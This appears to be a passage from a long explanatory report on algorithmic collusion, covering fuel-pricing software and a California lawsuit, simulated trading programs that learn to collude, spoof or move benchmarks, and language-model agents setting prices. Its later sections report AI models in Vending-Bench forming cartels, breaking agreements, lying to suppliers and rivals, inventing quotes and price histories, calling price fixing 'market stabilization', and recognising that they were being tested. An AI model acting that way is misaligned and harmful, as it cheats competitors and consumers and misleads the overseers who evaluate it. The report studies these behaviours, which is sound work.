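Constant undercutting hurts the sellers who pay for these tools, so their makers added "resetting" strategies. A resetting program regularly raises its price to get competitors to raise theirs, and Musolff found that they often do. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, reports that companies advertise repricers that "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7" once a seller has won the Buy Box. It adds that some of these tools are simple if-then rules and that the sellers don't appear to share confidential data.

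The supplier's staff saw that price wars were hurting their customers and wrote the reset as a remedy, much as Amazon did with Nessie. The company, rather than the program, did the learning, over successive versions of its product. In price records alone, however, a reset can look like an invitation to collude that a program discovered by trial and error.

### More recent field evidence

Brazil's competition authority has investigated Aprix, a company that sells fuel-pricing software. Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026) describes a study by the authority's economists, who used weekly prices from 2015 to 2022. They compared how prices changed at Aprix's clients and at other stations in the same municipality. The result was statistically significant but, according to Truth on the Market, legally inconclusive.

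The economists had no exact adoption dates. They treated early 2020 as the start for every client because Aprix reportedly grew its client base by 500 per cent that year. A station that signed up in 2021 therefore counted as a user for months before it had the software. The pandemic also sharply reduced traffic in early 2020, which may have affected clients and other stations differently.

Another problem is that comparison stations near the software's clients may raise their prices in response, which hides part of the software's effect. If the software leads clients to charge 6 centavos more and nearby stations follow with an increase of 4, the comparison shows an effect of only 2 centavos, although drivers pay more everywhere. The comparison misses more of the effect when other stations match more of the increase.

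Margins can also jump for reasons unrelated to software. When new fuel-price rules took effect in Germany on April 1, 2026, petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, according to a study of about 15,000 stations by ZEW Mannheim and DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf. The study compared the two weeks before and after the change. The increase is almost twice the 3.2 cents that the 2021 draft attributed to software in areas where both stations had adopted it. Smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins more than large chains did. If independents had also been buying pricing software that spring, a researcher who didn't know about the rules could easily have attributed the increase to the software.

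### The Kalibrate lawsuit

A lawsuit in California could provide evidence beyond price data. On June 22, 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action in federal court in Sacramento over fuel-pricing software made by Kalibrate, a British company. Rico (2026) reports in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* that the defendants include Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart and together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The case could become an early test of AB 325, California's new law on shared pricing algorithms.

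The complaint alleges that stations give Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales, and that the software uses competitors' data to keep prices high. It also says that Kalibrate showed potential customers competing stations' private sales volumes. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* describes a feature for "restorations", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. Customers can allegedly use the feature to start or join a restoration.

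None of this has been proven. Kalibrate says on its website that each retailer's AI is "completely separate, with no shared data or models", according to TopGir's *Lawsuit claims AI was used to manipulate prices*. If that is true, it would undermine the claim about shared data but would not rule out learned retaliation, because separate programs can respond to each other's posted prices, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did.

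The alleged price effects are hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports an alleged increase of up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel. The suit also cites an increase of about 6 cents, rising to 30 where many stations use the software. Rico attributes those figures to research on fuel-pricing software in general. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices*, however, a lawyer for the drivers presents them as the difference between stations with and without Kalibrate. Even if they describe Kalibrate's clients, an effect that grows with adoption has the same competing explanations as the German effect.

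The complaint also quotes an advertisement in which a station sells 2.2 per cent less fuel but earns $587 more a week. A station that had been charging too little could get that result by raising its price, even if its rivals did not raise theirs.

If the case reaches disclosure, the parties may have to hand over the dates when each station adopted the software, which neither the German nor the Brazilian researchers had. Records of restorations could show whether an employee started each one, a written rule triggered it, or a model recommended it. If employees started most of them, the feature would be evidence about the stations' managers and Kalibrate's designers, but little evidence of a learned strategy. The records could also show how often managers overrode the software and whether one client's private data ever affected another's price.

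### Records that could settle the question

To find out whether a deployed program learned to retaliate, investigators would need a log of what it observed before each decision, what price it recommended and what price the station posted. The log should also mark which prices were random trials or human overrides. Otherwise, investigators could mistake a manager's retaliation against a competitor for the program's.

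They would also need the exact definition of the reward, including how far ahead it counts profit. If the program maximizes each day's profit separately, foresight probably doesn't explain its high prices.

The update schedule and a saved copy of each version would show when the software first retaliated against price cuts. If the version installed on the first day already did so, the supplier either wrote that response or trained it in advance. If early versions did not respond to price cuts but later ones retaliated, and nobody had edited the rules in between, learning from live results would be by far the most likely cause.

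Investigators can also run experiments on saved copies. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated scenarios and flag any that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Hillenbrand and colleagues did something similar with rules their participants had written, replaying the saved rules against new opponents. With a commercial program, investigators could repeat Tran and Yu's experiment, forcing a price cut in one of two copies of a simulated market. They would have to model how customers react, and a poor model could make a profitable cut look unprofitable.

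Such a test shows what the program does, but a handwritten rule could also pass it. To check for forward-looking choice, investigators could let a copy of the program keep learning against a rival whose price never changes, and see whether it undercuts more than a copy whose rival still retaliates.

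## Trading algorithms that learn to collude or to move a benchmark

A trading program's own orders affect the price it pays and the prices that follow. If it buys heavily, the price rises, and other traders may take the rise as a sign of new information about the asset. Researchers have found learning programs that profit from this effect, either by holding back their orders together or by moving a price that serves as a benchmark. All of these results come from simulated markets.

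### Orders that move the price

Suppose a share usually trades at $100, but two funds know that it is worth $112 today. Each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

| Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

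The first row shows the competitive outcome, in which neither fund gains if it alone changes its order. Both do better if they both buy less, but then each has a reason to buy more than the other, just as a shop has a reason to undercut its rivals.

Trading also offers many more rounds of practice than retail pricing does. In the main study of informed traders, programs needed at least 20 million rounds to settle. A program that sets a petrol station's price every hour would take almost 2,300 years to complete 20 million rounds, while one trading on an American stock exchange, at one round every hundredth of a second, would take less than nine trading days.

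That comparison makes the informed traders' learning look faster than it would be, because a round isn't complete until the program finds out what it earned. In the study, each round involves a new asset whose value becomes known at the end, like an option about to expire. A fund that traded 100 such contracts every day would still need about 800 years. Fast trading speeds up learning for programs that buy and sell within moments, such as market makers. Other programs would have to do most of their learning in simulation, where hedge funds often train them anyway.

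### Informed traders that hold back

The study is by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. It extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle and has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders know what the asset will be worth at the end of the round and choose how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Some investors ignore news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above.
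- A market maker sees the combined orders of the first two groups, but not who placed them, and sets the price. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the asset's value.

The informed traders use Q-learning. Each program observes the previous price and the asset's previous and current values, then picks one of 15 order sizes. It never sees a rival's order, but if the previous price moved a long way towards the previous value, somebody probably traded aggressively.

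With two informed traders, the programs earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise the researchers tried. When noise was low and many investors ignored news, the programs captured on average about 75 per cent of the extra profit that perfect cooperation would bring. Perfect cooperation adds only an eighth to competitive profits in this market, so in the share example the programs would earn $1,750 instead of $1,600.

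The investors who ignored news bore nearly all of the cost in this setting. With much more noise, they bore about four-fifths and noise traders bore the rest.

Prices also became less useful to everyone else. When the two funds hold back fully, the price stops at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value of $112. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. If the funds always cut their orders by a quarter, this measure falls by 44 per cent. In the simulations, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger and liquidity was lower when there was more collusion.

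### Retaliation triggered by the price

The programs reached high profits in two ways, depending on the market. When noise was low and many investors ignored news, nearly all runs ended in a price-trigger strategy, in which traders place small orders as long as the price moves moderately and trade aggressively for a while after it moves too far.

The programs learned this in stages, and none reasoned about what its rival had done. While they traded mostly at random, large orders earned the most. As random trades became rarer, the programs all placed large orders against each other and lowered their estimates for those orders. Through occasional exploration, they then learned that small orders earned more after a moderate price move, and small orders led to another moderate move. After a strong move, large orders still had the highest estimates, so the programs went back to them.

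Dou and colleagues tested the finished programs by adding an unexpected noise order that pushed the price too far. Orders equal to 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent of a program's average trade set off similar bursts of aggressive trading in the next round and weaker ones in the round after. An order of 0.25 per cent had no effect. This fits a trigger with a threshold, but the smallest noise order was about a tenth of the gap between neighbouring order sizes, so it may have been too small to register on the programs' coarse list of prices.

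The extra order came from a noise trader, so the programs also punished a rival that had done nothing wrong. In retail pricing, price wars after a harmless price increase were some evidence against reading the wars as punishment. Here theory predicts such mistakes, because traders who see only the price can't distinguish a rival's aggressive trading from random orders. A better test would be an order that made the price move less than expected. A price-trigger strategy should ignore it, but a program that trades aggressively after anything unfamiliar would react.

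### Giving up on large orders too early

The second route does not require retaliation. It appeared when noise was high or when few investors ignored news. When few investors ignore news, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from orders, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to hide what they know. In both cases, the last price reveals little about what rivals did.

Suppose fund B buys 300 shares. Fund A earns $2,000 on average if it buys 400 and $1,800 if it buys 300, so the larger order is better. But if noise traders happen to buy 500 shares, the larger order earns nothing and the smaller one earns $300. If they happen to sell 500, the larger order earns $4,000 and the smaller one $3,300.

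A program that has bad luck with the large order lowers its estimate of the order's value and stops placing it, so it doesn't find out that the estimate is too low. After good luck, it keeps placing the order until ordinary results bring the estimate down. Large orders have more variable results, so programs are more likely to abandon them by mistake. The shop's bandit had the same trouble with €12 on its second day. When several traders make this mistake with large orders, they all earn more.

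When the researchers forced one of these programs to trade more aggressively for a round, the other did not react. More noise also raised the profit gain here, but lowered it in markets where programs relied on retaliation.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling conduct "collusion" when the researchers themselves say it involves no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for these noisy markets, where each program simply earns less than it could. Dou and colleagues accept that the second route may not be collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it, but argue that it harms the market in much the same way.

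It is less clear whether it would last. A fund with better software could place the larger orders and take the extra profit. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues call this improbable, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. The funds as a group therefore have a reason to keep their software simple, but a single fund might profit for a long time before its rivals worked out what it was doing.

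A more convincing reason to expect persistence is that funds may use similar software from the start. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well even if individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. Programs trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same errors.

### Market makers that charge too much

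Market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap, or spread, has to cover their losses to customers who know more than they do, a problem called adverse selection. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, let Q-learning programs set these prices. The programs learned to account for adverse selection, but they also charged a markup over the competitive price. An earlier version of the paper found that the markup shrank as the number of market makers grew.

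The markup was larger when there was no adverse selection. The researchers attribute this to noisy feedback, which makes it hard for a program to tell whether a lower price is more profitable. Retaliation can't explain it, because the programs had no memory of past prices. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, adds that the programs stop exploring too soon. This closely resembles the second route among informed traders. Cartea and colleagues have also studied market making with a bandit algorithm.

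The programs' spreads responded more to an increase in adverse selection than to a decrease, a pattern that regulators could look for in real data. Human dealers might also be quicker to widen a spread than to narrow it, so the pattern alone would be fairly weak evidence of learning software.

### Moving the benchmark itself

The programs described so far did well on a measure without altering it. The advertising bidder, for example, didn't change how the platform counted credited sales. A program can also influence the measure itself, changing the number without changing what it is supposed to represent.

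A financial benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, that determines who pays whom under other contracts. Traders who hold those contracts can profit by manipulating the benchmark. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with one trader whose holdings outside that market depended on a benchmark. The other traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a simple strategy or one found by reinforcement learning with neural networks.

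The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more on its outside holdings. In a hypothetical example, it loses $3,000 on its trades but raises the benchmark by 50 cents, and it holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every dollar of increase. The contract pays $5,000, leaving the manipulator $2,000 ahead. The other party to the contract loses $5,000, even if they never traded in the market.

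The manipulating program is rewarded for making money, which is what its owner wants, so there is no gap between its reward and the owner's goal. The gap is between the benchmark and market value, for which the benchmark's users rely on it as a proxy. But the researchers gave the program its stake in the benchmark, so it only had to learn how to profit from that stake.

### Misleading orders and profitable round trips

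Spoofing means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a second program to recognize its behaviour. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learner rewarded only for profit, which learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the recognizer to adjust the reward, the learner avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than spoofing would have earned. The recognizer is also a proxy for honest trading, so a stronger learner might find misleading orders that the recognizer misses.

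In other experiments, the program has less to discover for itself. One from 2016 included manipulative actions among the program's options and tested when it would choose them.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a neural-network learner whose only actions were ordinary buying and selling. In their market, a trader can profit purely from its own effect on the price, because the effect of a trade doesn't grow in proportion to its size. The learner had to finish each 21-step episode with no holdings, so it could not profit simply by owning an asset that rose in price.

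After 500 episodes, the learner made a small average profit when the market's volatility was low or moderate. At moderate volatility, its profit was about a third of what a simple plan earned with full knowledge of the market. A statistical method that was given the right kind of model, but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data, lost money. At high volatility, the learner's profit was too small to distinguish from chance.

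The learner bought for 20 steps and sold at the end, but this pattern is weak evidence of foresight. The reward at each step included credit for buying, and the rules required the final sale. When Tsaknaki and colleagues changed the sign of that credit, the learner sold first instead. A program that maximized only its next reward could have traded in the same direction.

### Foresight and the other tests

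The best evidence for forward-looking choice comes from the informed traders. Dou and colleagues trained programs with discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95. Programs with higher discount factors, which give later profit more weight, colluded more in the low-noise market, but the discount factor made little difference in the high-noise market. Researchers studying retail pricing worried that the discount factor might affect prices only by changing how well programs learn. If that were the whole explanation here, we would expect some effect in both markets.

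The extra profit in the low-noise market also disappeared when the programs could not observe the last price. Without that price, a program can't retaliate. But its table shrinks from 46,500 entries to 1,500, which makes learning much easier, so this result would be less convincing on its own. In numerical tests, the researchers found no small change of strategy that would have benefited a program. Longer plans might still be profitable, as they were against most of the retail programs.

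It is harder to tell whether the benchmark manipulator looks ahead. The program accepts trading losses in return for a gain on its contract. If that gain arrives only after the trades, the program must be giving weight to later reward, but it needs no foresight if it is rewarded for each movement in the benchmark as it trades.

All of these programs learn from the consequences of their trades. Byrd's learner and Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner also changed their behaviour when the reward changed, as a system that is still learning must do to show contingent response. A similar test for the benchmark manipulator would reverse the contract so that a lower benchmark paid more. If the program pursues the payoff, it should learn to push the benchmark down.

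A transfer test could pair trading algorithms from different training runs, with their learning switched off. Retail pricing algorithms mostly failed that test. Trading algorithms might do better because they respond to a shared market price instead of a particular rival's prices, but they could also differ in which price movements trigger retaliation.

### What regulators have reported

There is much less evidence from live markets. According to Dou and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has warned that trading programs might learn to collude, and Gary Gensler, then its chair, observed that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. As they relay his remark, he didn't identify a program or a set of trades, or say whether the machines had learned to cooperate or were following written rules.

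Learning software has reached real exchanges. The SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but this approval is not evidence that the software colludes or manipulates prices.

To detect collusion, supervisors who can link orders to firms could check whether several informed traders become aggressive just after a price has moved further than the news justifies, as happened in the simulations. As with petrol prices, they would also need the programs' training records to rule out that someone had programmed this behaviour directly. To detect manipulation, they would need to know what else the firm held, since a run of losing trades makes sense only if the firm also holds a contract that gains from them. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that market-abuse rules developed around human intent, which is hard to establish when a program's only instruction was to make money.

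## Language-model agents that set prices and run businesses

A language model starts with whatever it learned from its training text about shops, price wars and cartels, while a Q-learning program starts with a table of numbers that contains nothing about markets. Companies train language models first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. A shop owner can state the goal in a sentence instead of coding a reward. Before it has sold anything, the model can write out how a rival might respond to a price cut, which a Q-learning program can learn only by making the cut many times.

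The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs a shop. Unlike a frozen pricing table, it can still adapt, because each request includes recent prices and profits and the notes it wrote earlier.

### GPT-4 in the two-firm market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market. They have since extended the study, most recently in August 2026. In each of 300 periods, each firm's model received its goal, its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and the prices from the last 100 periods along with its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It then updated these notes and chose a price. Nobody told it how demand worked or that its rival was software, and the firms could communicate only through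 their prices.

The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore. In the first, called the profit prompt here, they also told the model not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the second, the undercutting prompt, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

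Over 21 runs, each prompt led to average prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The undercutting prompt produced an average price of 1.69, and the profit prompt produced clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93. If the agents set one price an hour, 300 periods take less than two weeks, whereas typical Q-learning programs would need 97 years.

The undercutting prompt apparently worked by changing what the model focused on. It didn't teach the model anything new, because with each prompt the model answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent.

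Fish and colleagues also told the model that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Q-learning programs mostly charge less when they give later profit less weight. The language model's nearly unchanged price is only weak evidence that it gave later profit no weight, because the instruction was mild. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and it can still gain from high prices.

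In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit prompt with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit was only 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If two firms had both charged 1.79 throughout, that figure would have been 89 per cent. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal between firms, runs or periods, so the average price overstates how successful the collusion was.

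### Adding a worry about price wars

The model's plans sometimes mentioned price wars, usually as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs. They replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and asked for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower.

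The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so the erasure can't explain both results. The inserted sentences evidently mattered, but their effects were small compared with the 0.22 by which the average price exceeded the competitive level under the undercutting prompt. Explicit worry about a price war was also rare, with only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioning one.

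The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the price set by a model with the profit prompt was about 1 cent lower in the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is smaller than Tran and Yu's benchmark for ordinary competition. Forcing a price cut, as researchers did with Q-learning programs, would be a better test.

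### Markets with four different models

Real competitors may well buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case in September 2026 with four firms and inexpensive models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination of models ran 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

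| Models running the four firms | Average price | Average profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
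| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

GPT earned low profits in its own market because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Profits fell most clearly when there was one firm of each kind, and the differences for particular pairs could be due to chance.

Some of the high prices can't have come from learning in this market, because every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50 before either had any results. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival newly undercut a firm by at least a cent, Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms 18 per cent.

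Such weak responses would do little to deter undercutting. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while its rivals stayed put would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. DeepSeek firms charged slightly less than Gemini firms, 1.79 on average compared with 1.85, and earned noticeably more. Prices seem to stay high because the models miss chances to undercut, rather than because retaliation deters them, though the models might respond more strongly to a large cut. Lee also turned the models' reasoning off or to the minimum, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before choosing a price.

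An owner can also tell a language model not to collude, which isn't possible with a Q-learning table. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested such a ban in markets where language models choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, the ban did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Collusion despite a ban is better evidence of a proxy failure than learned collusion between Q-learning programs, because the owner has said that profit isn't all that matters. However, the models may not have recognized what they were doing as collusion.

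### Cartels and lies in simulated businesses

Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance, so some ruthlessness is to be expected. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

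Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there in early 2026, according to Futurism. In a July game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026). When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to penalize Opus.

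Sol may have planned the cut when it proposed the agreement, which would have required a kind of foresight that none of the pricing tables had. Or it may have noticed the opportunity only after the others had agreed. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs recorded Opus 5 breaking 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

The table below also draws on NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* and two pieces by Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

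| Model | Price agreements | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations | Largely absent from negotiations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs of those simulations | Invented a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Falsely claimed to have better offers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part | Invented price histories |
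| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up a number on purpose. Ordinary mistakes about prices don't count.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were given the same goal but treated rivals in opposite ways. This suggests that how a language model acts on an instruction to make money depends heavily on its earlier training. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 versus $11,182). Refusing to collude can't explain this difference, because those runs had no competitors.

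The models' reasons for refusing differ too. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as putting ethics above the gains from collusion, while Opus 4.8 called collusion risky and "probably against the rules". A model that refuses because it expects a penalty in the simulation might collude where it expects none. Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then pursued it as "market stabilization".

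Some models also realize that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Conduct in such a test is therefore only moderate evidence of how a model would behave in a real market. Results also depend on the test. TechFeed notes that, days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models.

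### Real shops

Models have had less success with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the first AI shopkeeper gave goods away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and both businesses were still losing money in September.

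In December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models start businesses of their own. One had made four sales and lost $177, and another had made two and lost $503. No price agreements appear in these accounts, but an office shop has no obvious competitor to make one with. So far, the real trials are better evidence of whether models can run a business than of how they would treat rivals.

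### Whether written reasoning is evidence of a goal

A model that writes "avoid a price war" may be repeating what business books say, or it may set its price some other way and then write a plausible explanation. Lee cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it produced its answer, and so treats the models' plans only as description.

In four of Lee's 20 Gemini-only runs, all four firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. They used the language of collusion correctly, but it didn't describe their situation. Each firm was earning 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit, and if only one firm had cut its price to 2.05, it would have earned about 0.46.

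A model's written reasoning is more convincing as an explanation of its behavior when it predicts something specific. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 wrote that the prices it had agreed with a supplier were about 1.2 times a benchmark, and that it would set counter-prices at about 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 0.79 times the agreed prices. It then emailed a new supplier a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged, and every figure was 0.78 to 0.80 times the real price. The written calculation very probably produced those numbers. But the passage called them counter-prices and didn't mention presenting them as real, so reasoning can describe a calculation accurately and still leave out the deception.

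Fish and colleagues' experiment with inserted plans most directly addresses the worry that reasoning has no effect, because it shows that a plan can change the next price. However, developers train language models to follow instructions, and an inserted plan works much like an instruction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's original plans gave its real reasons. The model also raised or lowered its price by about the same amount, depending on the inserted plan. A model that checked each plan against its likely profit might have resisted one of them, though in the first few periods it had little data to check against.

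The effect of the prompts is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Two prompts with the same goal led to different results, but this could happen even if the model was looking for the most profitable price both times. Several prices can be stable when firms respond to each other, and the wording may only have influenced which one the firms reached.

A stronger experiment would keep the prompt the same but pair the model with a rival that never responds to price cuts, for long enough that the model could learn this. If the prospect of retaliation keeps the model's price high, its notes should mention retaliation less and its price should fall. If the price falls but the notes still mention the risk of a price war, the notes probably didn't give the real reason for the high price. If neither changes, habit or imitation becomes the better explanation. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee ran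 this test.

### How far the older pricing programs resemble language models

A language model that sets prices is better understood as a different kind of system from a Q-learning program, rather than a more capable one. A Q-learning program's high prices come from the profits it earned in one market, whereas Gemini's opening price came from its earlier training. Changing a few words of a prompt also shifted GPT-4's prices, even though the goal and the market stayed the same. Evidence that Q-learning programs pursue profit therefore gives little reason to expect the same of a newly installed language model.

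Language models may also be better than Q-learning algorithms at colluding with new rivals. Luo and colleagues found that models which had colluded more in earlier games tended to restore collusion with a new opponent, even after that opponent had exploited them. Frozen Q-learning policies mostly failed to keep prices high when they met a new partner. But the language models could draw on a record of earlier play, so the result shows that they can adapt without retraining. It doesn't show that they have a lasting goal of keeping prices high.

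The older programs are more useful for thinking about how language models are trained. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, during which the consequences of a model's outputs do shape its later behaviour. If a company rewarded a model for profits in thousands of simulated shops, the model might well discover strategies nobody had described to it, as Q-learning programs did. Fish and colleagues consider it an open question what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. Comparing a model before and after training on shop profits, with the same market and prompt, would show how much of its pricing came from reward and how much from text.
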